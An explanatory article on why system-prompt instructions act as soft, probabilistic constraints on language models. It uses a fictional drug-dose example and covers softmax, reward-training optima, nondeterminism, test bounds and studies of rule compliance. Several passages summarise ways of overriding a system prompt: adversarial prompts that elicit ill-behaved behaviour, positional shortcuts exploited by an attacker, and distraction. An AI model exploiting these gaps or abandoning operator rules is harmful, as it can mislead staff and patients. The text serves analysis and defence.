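# Why system-prompt instructions such as "use only approved data" are soft constraints on language models, and what they cannot guarantee

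## What a system prompt is and how a model turns it into text

A system prompt is text placed before a conversation with a language model to tell the model how to behave. It is written by the operator, the organisation or developer that deploys the model. Operators use system prompts to set a tone, keep the conversation on topic, describe the tools available to the model and set rules. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a rough consensus that these instructions apply to the whole conversation and override any later message that conflicts with them. In prompts collected from two public libraries of custom assistants, they found an average of 5.1 rules per prompt that a reader could mark as obeyed or broken.

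Suppose a hospital runs an assistant for its ward staff, with the line "use only approved data" in the system prompt. The approved data are the records that the operator permits the model to use. They list a daily dose of 40 mg for a fictional drug, Velmarin, but the model's training text included a figure of 80 mg. When a nurse asks for the dose, the hospital wants the model to answer 40 mg every time and to take that figure from the record. Whether the instruction can ensure either depends on how the model processes it.

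### From tokens to an answer

Software splits the nurse's question into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The model takes in the whole sequence and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, in which every token has a probability above zero, though often a very small one.

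Decoding picks a token from this distribution. The common method is sampling, a random draw in which more probable tokens come up more often. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less varied, and at temperature zero the software takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the model produces a stop token. In OpenAI's documented format for its gpt-oss models, one stop token marks a finished answer and another marks a request to call a tool.

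Suppose the reply to the nurse has reached "The approved daily dose of Velmarin is". The instruction, along with the record if it is in the sequence, raises the logit for 40, while the training text raises the logit for 80. Decoding picks one, and every later token depends on that pick. If it picks 80, the sentence may well continue "mg, according to the approved record", because those words are likely after that beginning. No step in the loop compares the number with the record. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an execution error, in which the model understands the task but gets the content wrong.

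### Where the system prompt sits

The model receives the operator's and the user's messages as one sequence, even though a chat window can make them seem to arrive through separate channels. Software called the chat template joins the messages end to end and adds role markers to show whose text is whose. In OpenAI's gpt-oss format, a message opens with a marker and the name of a role, a second marker introduces the content, and a third closes the message. The operator's text goes under the role "developer", because the "system" role carries settings such as the current date. OpenAI notes that the developer message is what people normally mean by "system prompt". In the hospital's case, the sequence holds the operator's rules, the nurse's question, perhaps a passage from the records, and finally a marker that opens the assistant's turn, after which the model's own tokens begin.

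The markers are tokens too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that model families mark the same role with entirely different tokens, set by each family's training template. Developers also choose what to put under each role. The developers of PLaMo 2, a language model, had training examples that paired an instruction with a separate input. According to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), they considered giving the instruction the higher rank of a system prompt, then decided to treat it as the user's message and the input as context.

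The markers are meant to convey rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines instruction privilege as the authority an instruction has based on how much the designer trusts its source. System messages usually rank above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools. Ordinary software firmly controls part of this arrangement. OpenAI specifies that the application sets the role of each message, so the nurse cannot give her question the operator's rank by typing a different label.

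The precedence a system prompt gets from its label is "not directly programmed but learned", as Mu and colleagues put it. People often compare this precedence to privilege in computing, but an operating system enforces privilege with code that runs every time an ordinary program tries to overwrite a protected file, and stops it. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that separating system from user messages does not establish a reliable hierarchy.

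### How a model learns to follow instructions

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights until it does this well. At this stage, the model continues text rather than following instructions, so it may well continue a question with more questions, as on an exam paper. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, changing the weights to make those responses more probable. A further stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, people's preferences or an automatic check determine their scores, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

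Models learn to prioritize the system prompt over user messages through the same kind of training. Mu and colleagues assembled 1,850 realistic system prompts and used another model to identify the rules in each. That model then wrote user messages, some compatible with the rules and some in conflict with them. A good response to a conflicting message follows the system prompt, and training on enough such responses makes the model more likely to do the same with system prompts that were not in its training data.

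A system prompt can strongly influence a model's replies. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) compares replies from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to a user who expects to be talking to Jack Sparrow, the film pirate. With the full system prompt, the model answered in character, and without it the model explained the film like a generic assistant. A single artificial token, trained to replace the whole prompt, produced close to the same behaviour. One case proves little about reliability, but it suggests that a system prompt works by shifting the model's next-token predictions, and that something other than a readable rule can produce much the same shift.

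Training can also tie that influence to the wrong feature of the text, such as its position. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. In one test, the system prompt told the model to check the user's message for a password and answer "Yes" or "No", while the user's message tried to make the reply begin with a different word. The logit of the attacker's word was initially far below those of "Yes" and "No". They then added harmless general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the password instruction. The logit of the attacker's word rose and the other two fell. Shifting only the numbers that encode each token's position also gradually weakened the instruction.

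Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to give special weight to whatever came nearest the beginning of the text, where the key instruction had always been in training. More varied training examples reduced the problem, though they expect new shortcuts to appear. Their model was small and their training set modest, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be in a large commercial system. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges the more general problem that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It also acknowledges that no training process can cover every case that comes up in real use.

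### What retrieval adds

The figure of 80 mg is part of the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights. The weights contain no entry for Velmarin that the hospital could open and correct, and no record of which document the figure came from.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to give a model current or private information. Software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and places them in the prompt before the model answers. For the nurse's question, a search of the approved records would return the Velmarin entry, and the model would then run on a sequence that contains "40 mg". The model can also output a search request midway through a reply. The software then runs the search, appends the result as a new message, and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

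This helps a great deal because the right figure is now in the text, but the wrong figure is still in the weights. If the search returns nothing, perhaps because the nurse misspelled the name, the text contains a rule about approved data and a question about a dose but no dose, so the only figure available to the model is the one from training.

The word "approved" is also a problem because the model may be unable to tell which documents are approved. The hospital may keep a register of them, but the model has only the text it is shown. OpenAI notes that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. If the search returns a withdrawn, undated version of the Velmarin entry, the model cannot tell that the approval has lapsed. Role markers do not solve this. Under the Model Spec, tool output and quoted text have no authority, so the model should disregard any commands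 in them unless a higher-ranking instruction authorises them. This is a sensible defence against hostile instructions in a document, but it does not help the model determine whether a dose is current.

### Soft and hard constraints

A soft constraint is a rule that makes violating outputs less likely without ruling them out. A hard constraint is a rule that prevents violating outputs from being produced or from taking effect. The instruction "use only approved data" in a system prompt is a soft constraint. Stronger wording, such as "never, under any circumstances, use unapproved data", may make violations even less likely, but it is still a soft constraint because it enters the model in the same way.

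The same rule can be soft or hard depending on where it is applied. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) compares the two arrangements. For the plain language model, the researchers put the rule, a pattern that the output had to match, in the prompt. For the constrained systems, they left the rule out of the prompt and passed it to a separate generation engine. An engine of this kind works on the decoding step. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes the standard mechanism, a set of valid next tokens at each point in the text. *ChopChop* (2025) gives the corresponding test, which is whether the text so far can still be completed into something that satisfies the rule. The software drops any continuation that fails. *ChopChop* calls such a method sound if every string it produces satisfies the rule.

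"Hard" and "soft" have a second meaning in research on instruction-following. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) calls a constraint hard if a program can check it, as with "exactly 100 words", and soft if checking it takes human judgement, as with an emotional tone. By that definition, a word limit is hard even when it is only a request in a prompt. In the sense that matters to the hospital, the limit remains soft until software acts on the word count.

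A program could enforce a dose of 40 mg, since it can read the number. It can't enforce the use of approved data in the same way, because a sentence's wording doesn't show where it came from. "40 mg" looks the same whether the model took it from the record or from its weights.

### Enforcement, determinism and verifiability

Operators who ask for a "guaranteed" answer may mean any of three properties. Enforcement means violations cannot occur. Determinism means the same input always gives the same output. Verifiability means someone can check that an answer came from the record.

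Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model's output deterministic on an ordinary server, although people often treat it as a safeguard for that reason. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different completions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with the load. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and each order produces slightly different rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one is chosen. With software that kept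 the order fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical, but such software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

Determinism is achievable, and it is useful for testing because an engineer can reproduce a fault. But a deterministic assistant that answers 80 mg will give that answer to every nurse who sends the same text. Determinism also doesn't help much when a nurse words the question slightly differently, because the model then receives a different input.

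Enforcing an instruction is also different from verifying that the model followed it. If the hospital's software blocked every Velmarin dose except 40 mg, the wrong number could never reach the ward, but nobody could tell from the reply whether the model had used the record. A pharmacist who has the record open can catch a wrong dose even when nothing prevented it. This check shows only that the answer agrees with the record, not that it came from there. A saved copy of the full prompt would show that the model had the record available, but not that the record affected the answer. A line in the reply naming the record as the source wouldn't prove this either, because the model generates that line through the same token-by-token loop.

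Regulators have taken an interest in the system prompt because it is the easiest part of this process to inspect. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers on such instructions, along with two policy documents that treat them as something to govern: a US executive order on AI in the federal government and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It finds that researchers disagree about what these instructions can achieve, while policy often assumes stable control, and it warns of a "false sense of control". An auditor can learn what the hospital intended by reading its system prompt, but has to look at the assistant's answers to learn what it tells nurses about Velmarin.

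## The mathematics of instructions and next-token probabilities

Softmax is the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the probability that $v$ comes next is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

with the sum running over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The constant $e$ is about 2.718. Raising it to a finite power always gives a number above zero, even if the power is very negative, which is why no token has a probability of zero.

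Suppose that before the hospital adds its instruction, the model gives "40" a logit of 2.0 and "80" a logit of 1.5. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so their ratio depends only on the gap between the two logits. Here the ratio is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65 to 1, so "80" has 38% of the two tokens' combined probability. The instruction then raises the logit of "40" by 4. This increases the gap to 4.5 and the ratio to about 90 to 1, and the share of "80" falls to about 1.1%.

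An instruction that added 10 would leave "80" with a probability of about 1 in 36,000, and one that added 20 would leave it with about 1 in 800 million. The probability would be exactly zero only if the logit for "80" were minus infinity. Software outside the model can set a logit to that value, but finite arithmetic on finite weights does not produce it. Computers do round extremely small numbers to zero, but in the common 32-bit format this happens only to tokens whose logits are about 100 or more below the highest, whether or not those tokens break a rule.

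These logits are invented. A real instruction does not add a fixed amount, and the operator cannot set how much it adds. The model recomputes every logit from the whole sequence, so the same sentence in the system prompt might add 4 when the nurse asks about Velmarin and 1 when she asks about another drug.

*Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) gives some evidence of how far a prompt can push a next-token distribution. The study set target distributions and searched for prompts that would make four open models, the largest with 8 billion weights, reproduce them. The search came very close when the target put nearly all the probability on a few tokens. It had most trouble with moderately spread-out targets, even when it could use artificial vectors in place of real words. The first result is encouraging for the hospital, which wants nearly all the probability on "40". But each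 search fitted one prompt to one distribution at one point in a text, and a system prompt has to work for questions its author has never seen.

A whole answer is a series of such choices. If the prompt is $x$ and the answer consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the chain rule of probability gives

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

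where the vertical bar means "given". A product of numbers above zero is itself above zero, so softmax leaves every answer possible, including the ones that break the rule.

Small risks also add up over a long answer. If a discharge summary states ten doses, and each has an independent 1.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong dose is about 10.5%. The model could also give the wrong dose without writing "80 mg", for example as "eighty milligrams" or "two 40 mg tablets". The probability of breaking the rule is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that break it.

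### A rule in the prompt and a filter on the answers

An operator who writes "use only approved data" would like the model to behave as if no other answers existed. There are two conditional probabilities that look as if they might describe this:

- p(answer | a prompt that contains the rule)
- p(answer | the answer obeys the rule)

The system prompt provides the first, and the operator usually hopes for the second.

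The software adds the system-prompt rule to the text it runs the model on, so the rule is one more piece of evidence about which token comes next. In ordinary writing, people state rules and then describe someone breaking them, so the presence of a rule does not imply that the following text obeys it. Even after instruction training, the model still predicts the next token from the text.

The second takes the model's distribution without the rule and removes every answer that breaks it:

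$$p(y \mid x,\ y \text{ obeys the rule}) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(y \mid x)\; b(y)$$

Here $b(y)$ is 1 if the answer obeys the rule and 0 if it does not, and $Z$ is the total probability of the obedient answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use this construction for a dialogue system that must never curse. (Their text prints the two values of $b$ the wrong way round, though the next sentence makes the intention clear.)

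Suppose that, without the rule, the model answers "40 mg" 50% of the time and "80 mg" 30% of the time, and says it can't find the record the other 20% of the time. The filter removes "80 mg" and rescales the rest to about 71% and 29%, so the ratio between them stays at 5 to 2. With the rule in the prompt, the three probabilities might instead be 90%, 1% and 9%. All three answers are still possible, and the ratio between the two acceptable ones changes to 10 to 1. Changing this ratio can be an advantage, because an instruction can make a model more likely to say that a record is missing, whereas a filter only selects from the answers the model was already likely to give.

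The simplest way to apply the filter is rejection sampling, in which the software generates answers until one passes the check. In the two-token example, this takes about 1.6 attempts per accepted answer without the instruction and about 1.01 with it, so it helps to use both. The filter blocks every violating answer, provided that someone can write a program that computes $b(y)$ correctly. A program can do this for the dose, but it can't determine where an answer came from using the wording alone.

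### What training can do to a forbidden answer

Better training might seem able to close the gap by driving the forbidden answers to zero. A common form of reinforcement learning for language models maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_0$ is the reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The first term is the average reward of the answers that $\pi$ produces. The second term subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' distributions, which is zero only when they are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For instruction-following, $y$ is a reply to a particular prompt, and the reward is higher when the reply obeys the rules in that prompt.

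Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\pi_0(y)\; e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

with $Z$ again making the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, is short. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over answers from $\pi$, and the reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Substituting both into the objective and collecting the logarithms gives

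$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

Training cannot change the last term, because it does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which is above zero for any finite reward, so every answer that was possible before training stays possible. For example, a reference model might give "40 mg" a probability of 62% and "80 mg" a probability of 38%, with rewards of 1 and −1 respectively. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio of "40 mg" to "80 mg" grows by a factor of $e^4$, as it did when the instruction added 4 to a logit, and "80 mg" again ends up at 1.1%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to about 1 in 800 million. Reaching zero would require a reward of minus infinity, which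 is equivalent to the filter $b(y)$.

This result describes the best solution to the objective, but training may stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training approaches the formula as it converges, and that an explicit KL penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference.

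Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward, or on several answers if they tie, and every other answer has zero probability. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite studies of translation, summarisation and other tasks in which maximising reward made text less fluent and more repetitive. However, a model with finite logits can only approach the collapsed distribution.

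A more practical obstacle is that standard training methods directly lower the probability of a bad answer only when the model happens to generate it during training, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. As bad answers get rarer, the model gets fewer direct corrections.

They demonstrated this with DistilGPT2, a very small model, on the single prompt "This man is a". They limited replies to two tokens so that they could calculate the total probability of replies containing words from a list of mostly swear words. Standard training reduced that probability quickly at first, then reduced it little further. They then trained a second model to produce low-reward replies and penalised the first model directly for those replies. This brought the probability much lower, while the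 average reward was nearly the same under all the methods. A model's average reward can therefore appear to have levelled off when its rare failures could still be made much less likely. The experiment is tiny, but the mechanism applies to any training that learns from a model's own samples.

### Prompts that overcome an instruction

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves, under three assumptions, that if a model gives an undesired behaviour a nonzero probability, some prompt can bring that behaviour out. The assumptions are that the model's distribution is a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, that the two parts stay distinguishable as the text grows longer, and that the ill-behaved part behaves badly on average whatever prompt it receives.

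The proof treats a prompt as evidence about which part is generating the text. The ill-behaved part starts with a small weight. Each added sentence multiplies the odds in its favour by the probability that it would produce that sentence, divided by the probability that the well-behaved part would. An attacker therefore supplies sentences that the ill-behaved part is more likely to produce than the well-behaved part is.

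Suppose the ill-behaved part has an initial weight of one in a billion, and each sentence from the attacker multiplies its odds by $e^5$, or about 150. That factor is at the low end of what Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. After five sentences, the ill-behaved part has about 99% of the weight. If it were a thousand times rarer at the start, the attacker would need only one or two more sentences, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

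A second theorem covers a fixed prompt placed first to encourage good behaviour, much like a system prompt. Under further assumptions, the attack has to grow in proportion to the length of that prompt, but a long enough attack still exists. In tests of the method on Llama 2 13B chat, good behaviour broke down within a few sentences, and a default aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

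The theorems depend heavily on their assumptions. Wolf and colleagues could not extract a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part from a real model, so they used a fine-tuned model as a stand-in for the ill-behaved part, and they leave open how well a mixture of two such parts describes real models. Their second theorem also treats the fixed prompt as a sample of well-behaved text, which is not quite the same as an instruction the model has been trained to obey. The theorems concern text chosen to cause a failure. They matter to the hospital if someone plants such text in a document or types it into the chat, but they give no estimate of how often a nurse's ordinary question would produce a wrong dose.

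### When decoding produces zeros

The argument so far applies to the model's distribution before decoding. Several common decoding methods set some tokens' probabilities to zero. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token, top-k decoding keeps the k most probable, and top-p decoding, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With "40" at 98.9% and "80" at 1.1%, neither greedy decoding nor top-p decoding with p set to 0.95 ever picks "80". A deployed assistant may therefore be unable to produce some answers.

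But all three methods discard tokens by rank, without checking whether a token breaks the rule. Suppose 80 mg appeared so often in the training text that "80" starts with a logit of 7.0. The instruction again raises "40" from 2.0 to 6.0. Sampling now gives the wrong dose about 73% of the time, and greedy decoding gives it every time. Greedy decoding therefore helps when the instruction has made the right answer the most likely one, and does harm otherwise. It also makes failures harder to notice by repetition, because a tester who asks the same question a hundred times will see the same answer each time, whether or not it is right.

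Some variation remains at temperature zero, as the Feynman test and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) show. Fixing the random seed, the usual remedy when a program's output varies, doesn't remove it, because a seed only makes random draws repeat and greedy decoding has none. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the randomness of these draws from numerical effects in the serving system, which need different fixes. The hardware itself may be consistent. When Thinking Machines repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results matched to the last bit.

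Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batch size changes the chosen token. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on the same texts both one at a time and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and at all 62 the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Rerunning the texts one at a time changed nothing. In a separate comparison of number formats, bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, produced 320 changes, and the 32-bit format produced none.

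In the hospital example, rounding could directly swap "40" and "80" only if they were nearly tied. Their gap is 4.5, and the disturbances in these tests were far too small to close it. Rounding could still affect the dose indirectly, because a harmless change early in a reply gives the model different text to continue, and so different logits when it reaches the dose.

Small rates per token also add up over a reply. In the same study's tests on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of generated texts differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Training the model to widen the gap between its top two tokens reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The training experiments used only very small models. Changes to the serving software can also alter the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports that changing only the component that computes attention,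 the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts. If the hospital updates its server software, its saved test answers may no longer match the live ones, even if the model and system prompt stay the same.

### What a clean test run establishes

Violation rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 800 million are both above zero, so the mathematics so far does not distinguish between them. At 10,000 answers a day, the first gives 100 wrong doses a day and the second gives one about every 220 years. A constraint that failed only at the second rate would still be soft, but no hospital would object to it. The case against relying on an instruction therefore depends on how often it fails. Theory does not give that rate, because the gap between logits depends on the model, the wording and the question.

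The acceptable failure rate depends on how many queries a system handles. Zhao and colleagues note that even a one-in-a-million failure rate is a large risk for a system that may handle billions of queries. At the hospital's 10,000 answers a day, the same rate would produce three or four failures a year.

Testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the hospital runs 3,000 independent test questions, drawn in the same way as real ones, and finds no wrong answers. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of a clean run is $(1-q)^{3000}$, which drops below 5% once $q$ exceeds about 0.1%. The hospital can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. In general, the limit after a clean run of $n$ tests is about $3/n$.

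At a failure rate of 0.1%, 10,000 answers a day would still include about ten failures. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. To show with the same confidence that failures average no more than one a day, the hospital would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. To show that they average no more than one a year, it would need about 11 million.

The conditions for this calculation are easy to break. If the 3,000 tests are 30 questions asked 100 times each with greedy decoding, the hospital has in effect run only 30 tests, and the limit is 9.5%. If the checker misses half of the wrong answers, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 0.16%. A team that then rewrites the system prompt until that test passes can't count the old tests towards the new version, because it has changed the system and chosen the new wording with those questions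 in mind.

The bound no longer applies when the inputs change. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong dose 0.01% of the time when the search finds the record and 20% of the time when it finds nothing. In the test set, the search fails for one question in a thousand. The overall failure rate is then about 0.03%, and a run of 3,000 tests has a 41% chance of showing no failures. The hospital now opens the assistant to a new ward whose staff use different abbreviations, and the search fails for 5% of their questions. The failure rate on that ward is about 1%, ten times the bound, even though the model and the system prompt are the same. A new drug, a longer conversation or a user who is trying to break the rule can also push the failure rate above the bound.

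### Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Counting passes and failures wastes information. If a question has a 1.1% chance of producing the wrong answer "80" under sampling, there is about a one-in-three chance that 100 runs will all be correct. An engineer who can read the model's probabilities could see the 1.1% after a single run.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method on this idea. They define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a sampled output shows the behaviour of interest. If $n$ queries have elicitation probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the chance that at least one output shows the behaviour is

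$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

The overall risk across many queries can be high even when every individual probability is low. Much of the risk often comes from a few bad queries, and a small test set probably does not include the worst ones. The method estimates how bad they will be. It takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, transforms them with the function $-\log(-\log p)$, and fits a straight line to them against the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

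Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each, which let them compare forecasts with actual results. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases across all their settings for this task. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for an operator because they make a system look safer than it is.

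Another of their experiments is closer to the hospital's situation. They generated 100,000 system prompts that set up an assistant for fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how likely the model was to choose a harmful option in multiple-choice questions under each prompt. The forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. The questions were artificial, and the model might behave differently in open conversation.

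An error of a factor of ten is large by most engineering standards. For the hospital, it could be the difference between one wrong dose a day and ten. The estimate is still much more useful than a test run with no errors, which gives only an upper limit on the error rate. The method requires either access to the model's probabilities or a lot of repeated sampling. Reading the probability of one exact sentence takes little computation, but it misses other wordings of the same wrong answer. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 outputs per query, and 500 for the substances where few queries had produced a harmful answer.

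The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues extended them to at most a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, and did not study what happens when the kind of query changes. Their method would fail on the new ward, just as the simpler bound does. They suggest also recalculating the highest elicitation probability as real queries arrive, which would make the method less vulnerable to such shifts. The hospital could then see the probability of "80" rising on the new ward before many nurses had received that answer.

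## Experiments on whether models follow rules in the system prompt

Researchers test whether a model follows its system prompt by writing a rule, sending a message that could lead the model to break it, and counting how often the model obeys. The compliance rate depends heavily on the rest of the model's input. The same model may obey a rule nearly every time when the user's request is compatible with it, but rarely when the user asks for the opposite.

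### Many rules in one prompt

Mu and colleagues tested whether models could follow several compatible rules at once. They took the system prompt of a real choose-your-own-adventure game and added 1 to 20 if–then rules, each requiring specific text under a specific condition. Prepared user messages triggered the conditions, and simple functions checked the output. The conversations were short and included no attempts to trick the model.

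All five models did reasonably well when given only a few rules, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. o3-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers, did better than GPT-4o. Each pass rate comes from 100 trials, so a rate near 50% could be off by about ten percentage points either way, far too little to explain the fall.

If a pass requires the model to obey every rule, part of the fall in the pass rate comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that obeys each rule 90% of the time, independently, obeys all of 5 rules 59% of the time and all of 20 rules 12% of the time. At 80% per rule, it obeys all 20 about 1% of the time. A pass rate near zero is therefore compatible with fairly good compliance with any single rule. That compliance doesn't help the hospital much if breaking any one of its rules makes a reply unacceptable.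 In that case, each added rule, even one about tone or abbreviations, makes an unacceptable reply more likely.

### When the user asks for something else

Mu and colleagues also built a test set called RealGuardrails from 14 system prompts based on real ones. It has 239 handwritten cases in which the user's message either fits the system prompt or conflicts with it, without special tricks. In one case, the system prompt limits the assistant to writing sales emails, and the user asks for an email to Tim Cook about cancelling an Apple TV subscription. GPT-4o declined, while the small open model Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. About half of the handwritten cases add a list of banned words to the system prompt, which made those cases significantly harder.

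Another 504 cases use 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, either translation or role-play, to distract the model. Examples spread over several turns of conversation generally distracted the model more than the same examples in one message, and in the multi-turn version, more examples increased the distraction. A similar drift could occur on the ward if a nurse has spent an hour getting the assistant to translate letters, because those exchanges are part of the text from which the model predicts its next reply.

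GPT-4o graded the replies, and its grades matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample of 134, so differences of a few points on this test are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Geng and colleagues tested direct contradictions between the system prompt and the user's message, using rules simple enough for a program to check. They combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of conflicting rules, such as English versus French, or at least 300 words versus fewer than 50. The system prompt contained one rule, and the user's message contained the task and the other rule. They then swapped the two rules, which gave 1,200 test items in total. In an emphasised version, the system prompt also included a statement that the model must always follow the system prompt's rule.

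The table shows the percentage of replies that obeyed the system prompt's rule and not the user's. The first column of figures is a baseline in which each model had only one rule. The first three columns use short task descriptions, and the last also includes longer ones and a version that repeated the task in both messages.

| Model | One rule, no conflict | Conflict | Conflict, rule emphasised | Average over all conflict versions |
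|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Llama-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 63.8 | 40.8 |

Each rule appeared in both positions, so a model that ignored the labels and always satisfied one of the two rules at random would score 50%. Every model averaged less than that, and the smaller models scored so far below 50% that they must usually have followed the user or satisfied neither rule.

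Emphasis helped every model in the short version, but repeating the task in both messages had mixed results, raising GPT-4o mini from 42.7% to 54.2% and lowering Llama-70B from 14.2% to 4.9%. Geng and colleagues also found that describing one rule as coming from an authority, an expert or a majority influenced the models more than the system and user labels did. They suggest that models learn these social cues from ordinary text before developers train them to rank messages.

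These results are weak evidence about a hospital assistant in 2026. The tested models are from the GPT-4o generation, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. The conflicts between user and system prompt are about format, where following the user does little harm. A nurse who asks for the Velmarin dose also isn't contradicting the system prompt, as the users in these experiments do. The closest equivalent on the ward would be a nurse who writes "the record is down, just tell me what you know".

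### Training models to rank instructions

Mu and colleagues improved compliance considerably with better training data. They first trained small open models on examples with realistic system prompts, which produced modest gains. They then added preference training, which uses pairs of good and bad replies to the same message and raises the probability of the good reply relative to the bad one. For 9,968 of these pairs, the good reply came from GPT-4o and the bad one from a weaker model that broke system prompts more often. Preference training produced large gains on some tests. After both steps, Llama 3.1 8B followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every test they used, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini to rank instructions.

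The researchers single out the bad examples as very effective, probably because they supply failures that a model's own samples rarely contain.

They also tried to strengthen the system prompt without any training, using a technique called classifier-free guidance. The software runs the model twice at each step, once with the system prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$z_v = z_v^{\text{without}} + \gamma\,\bigl(z_v^{\text{with}} - z_v^{\text{without}}\bigr)$$

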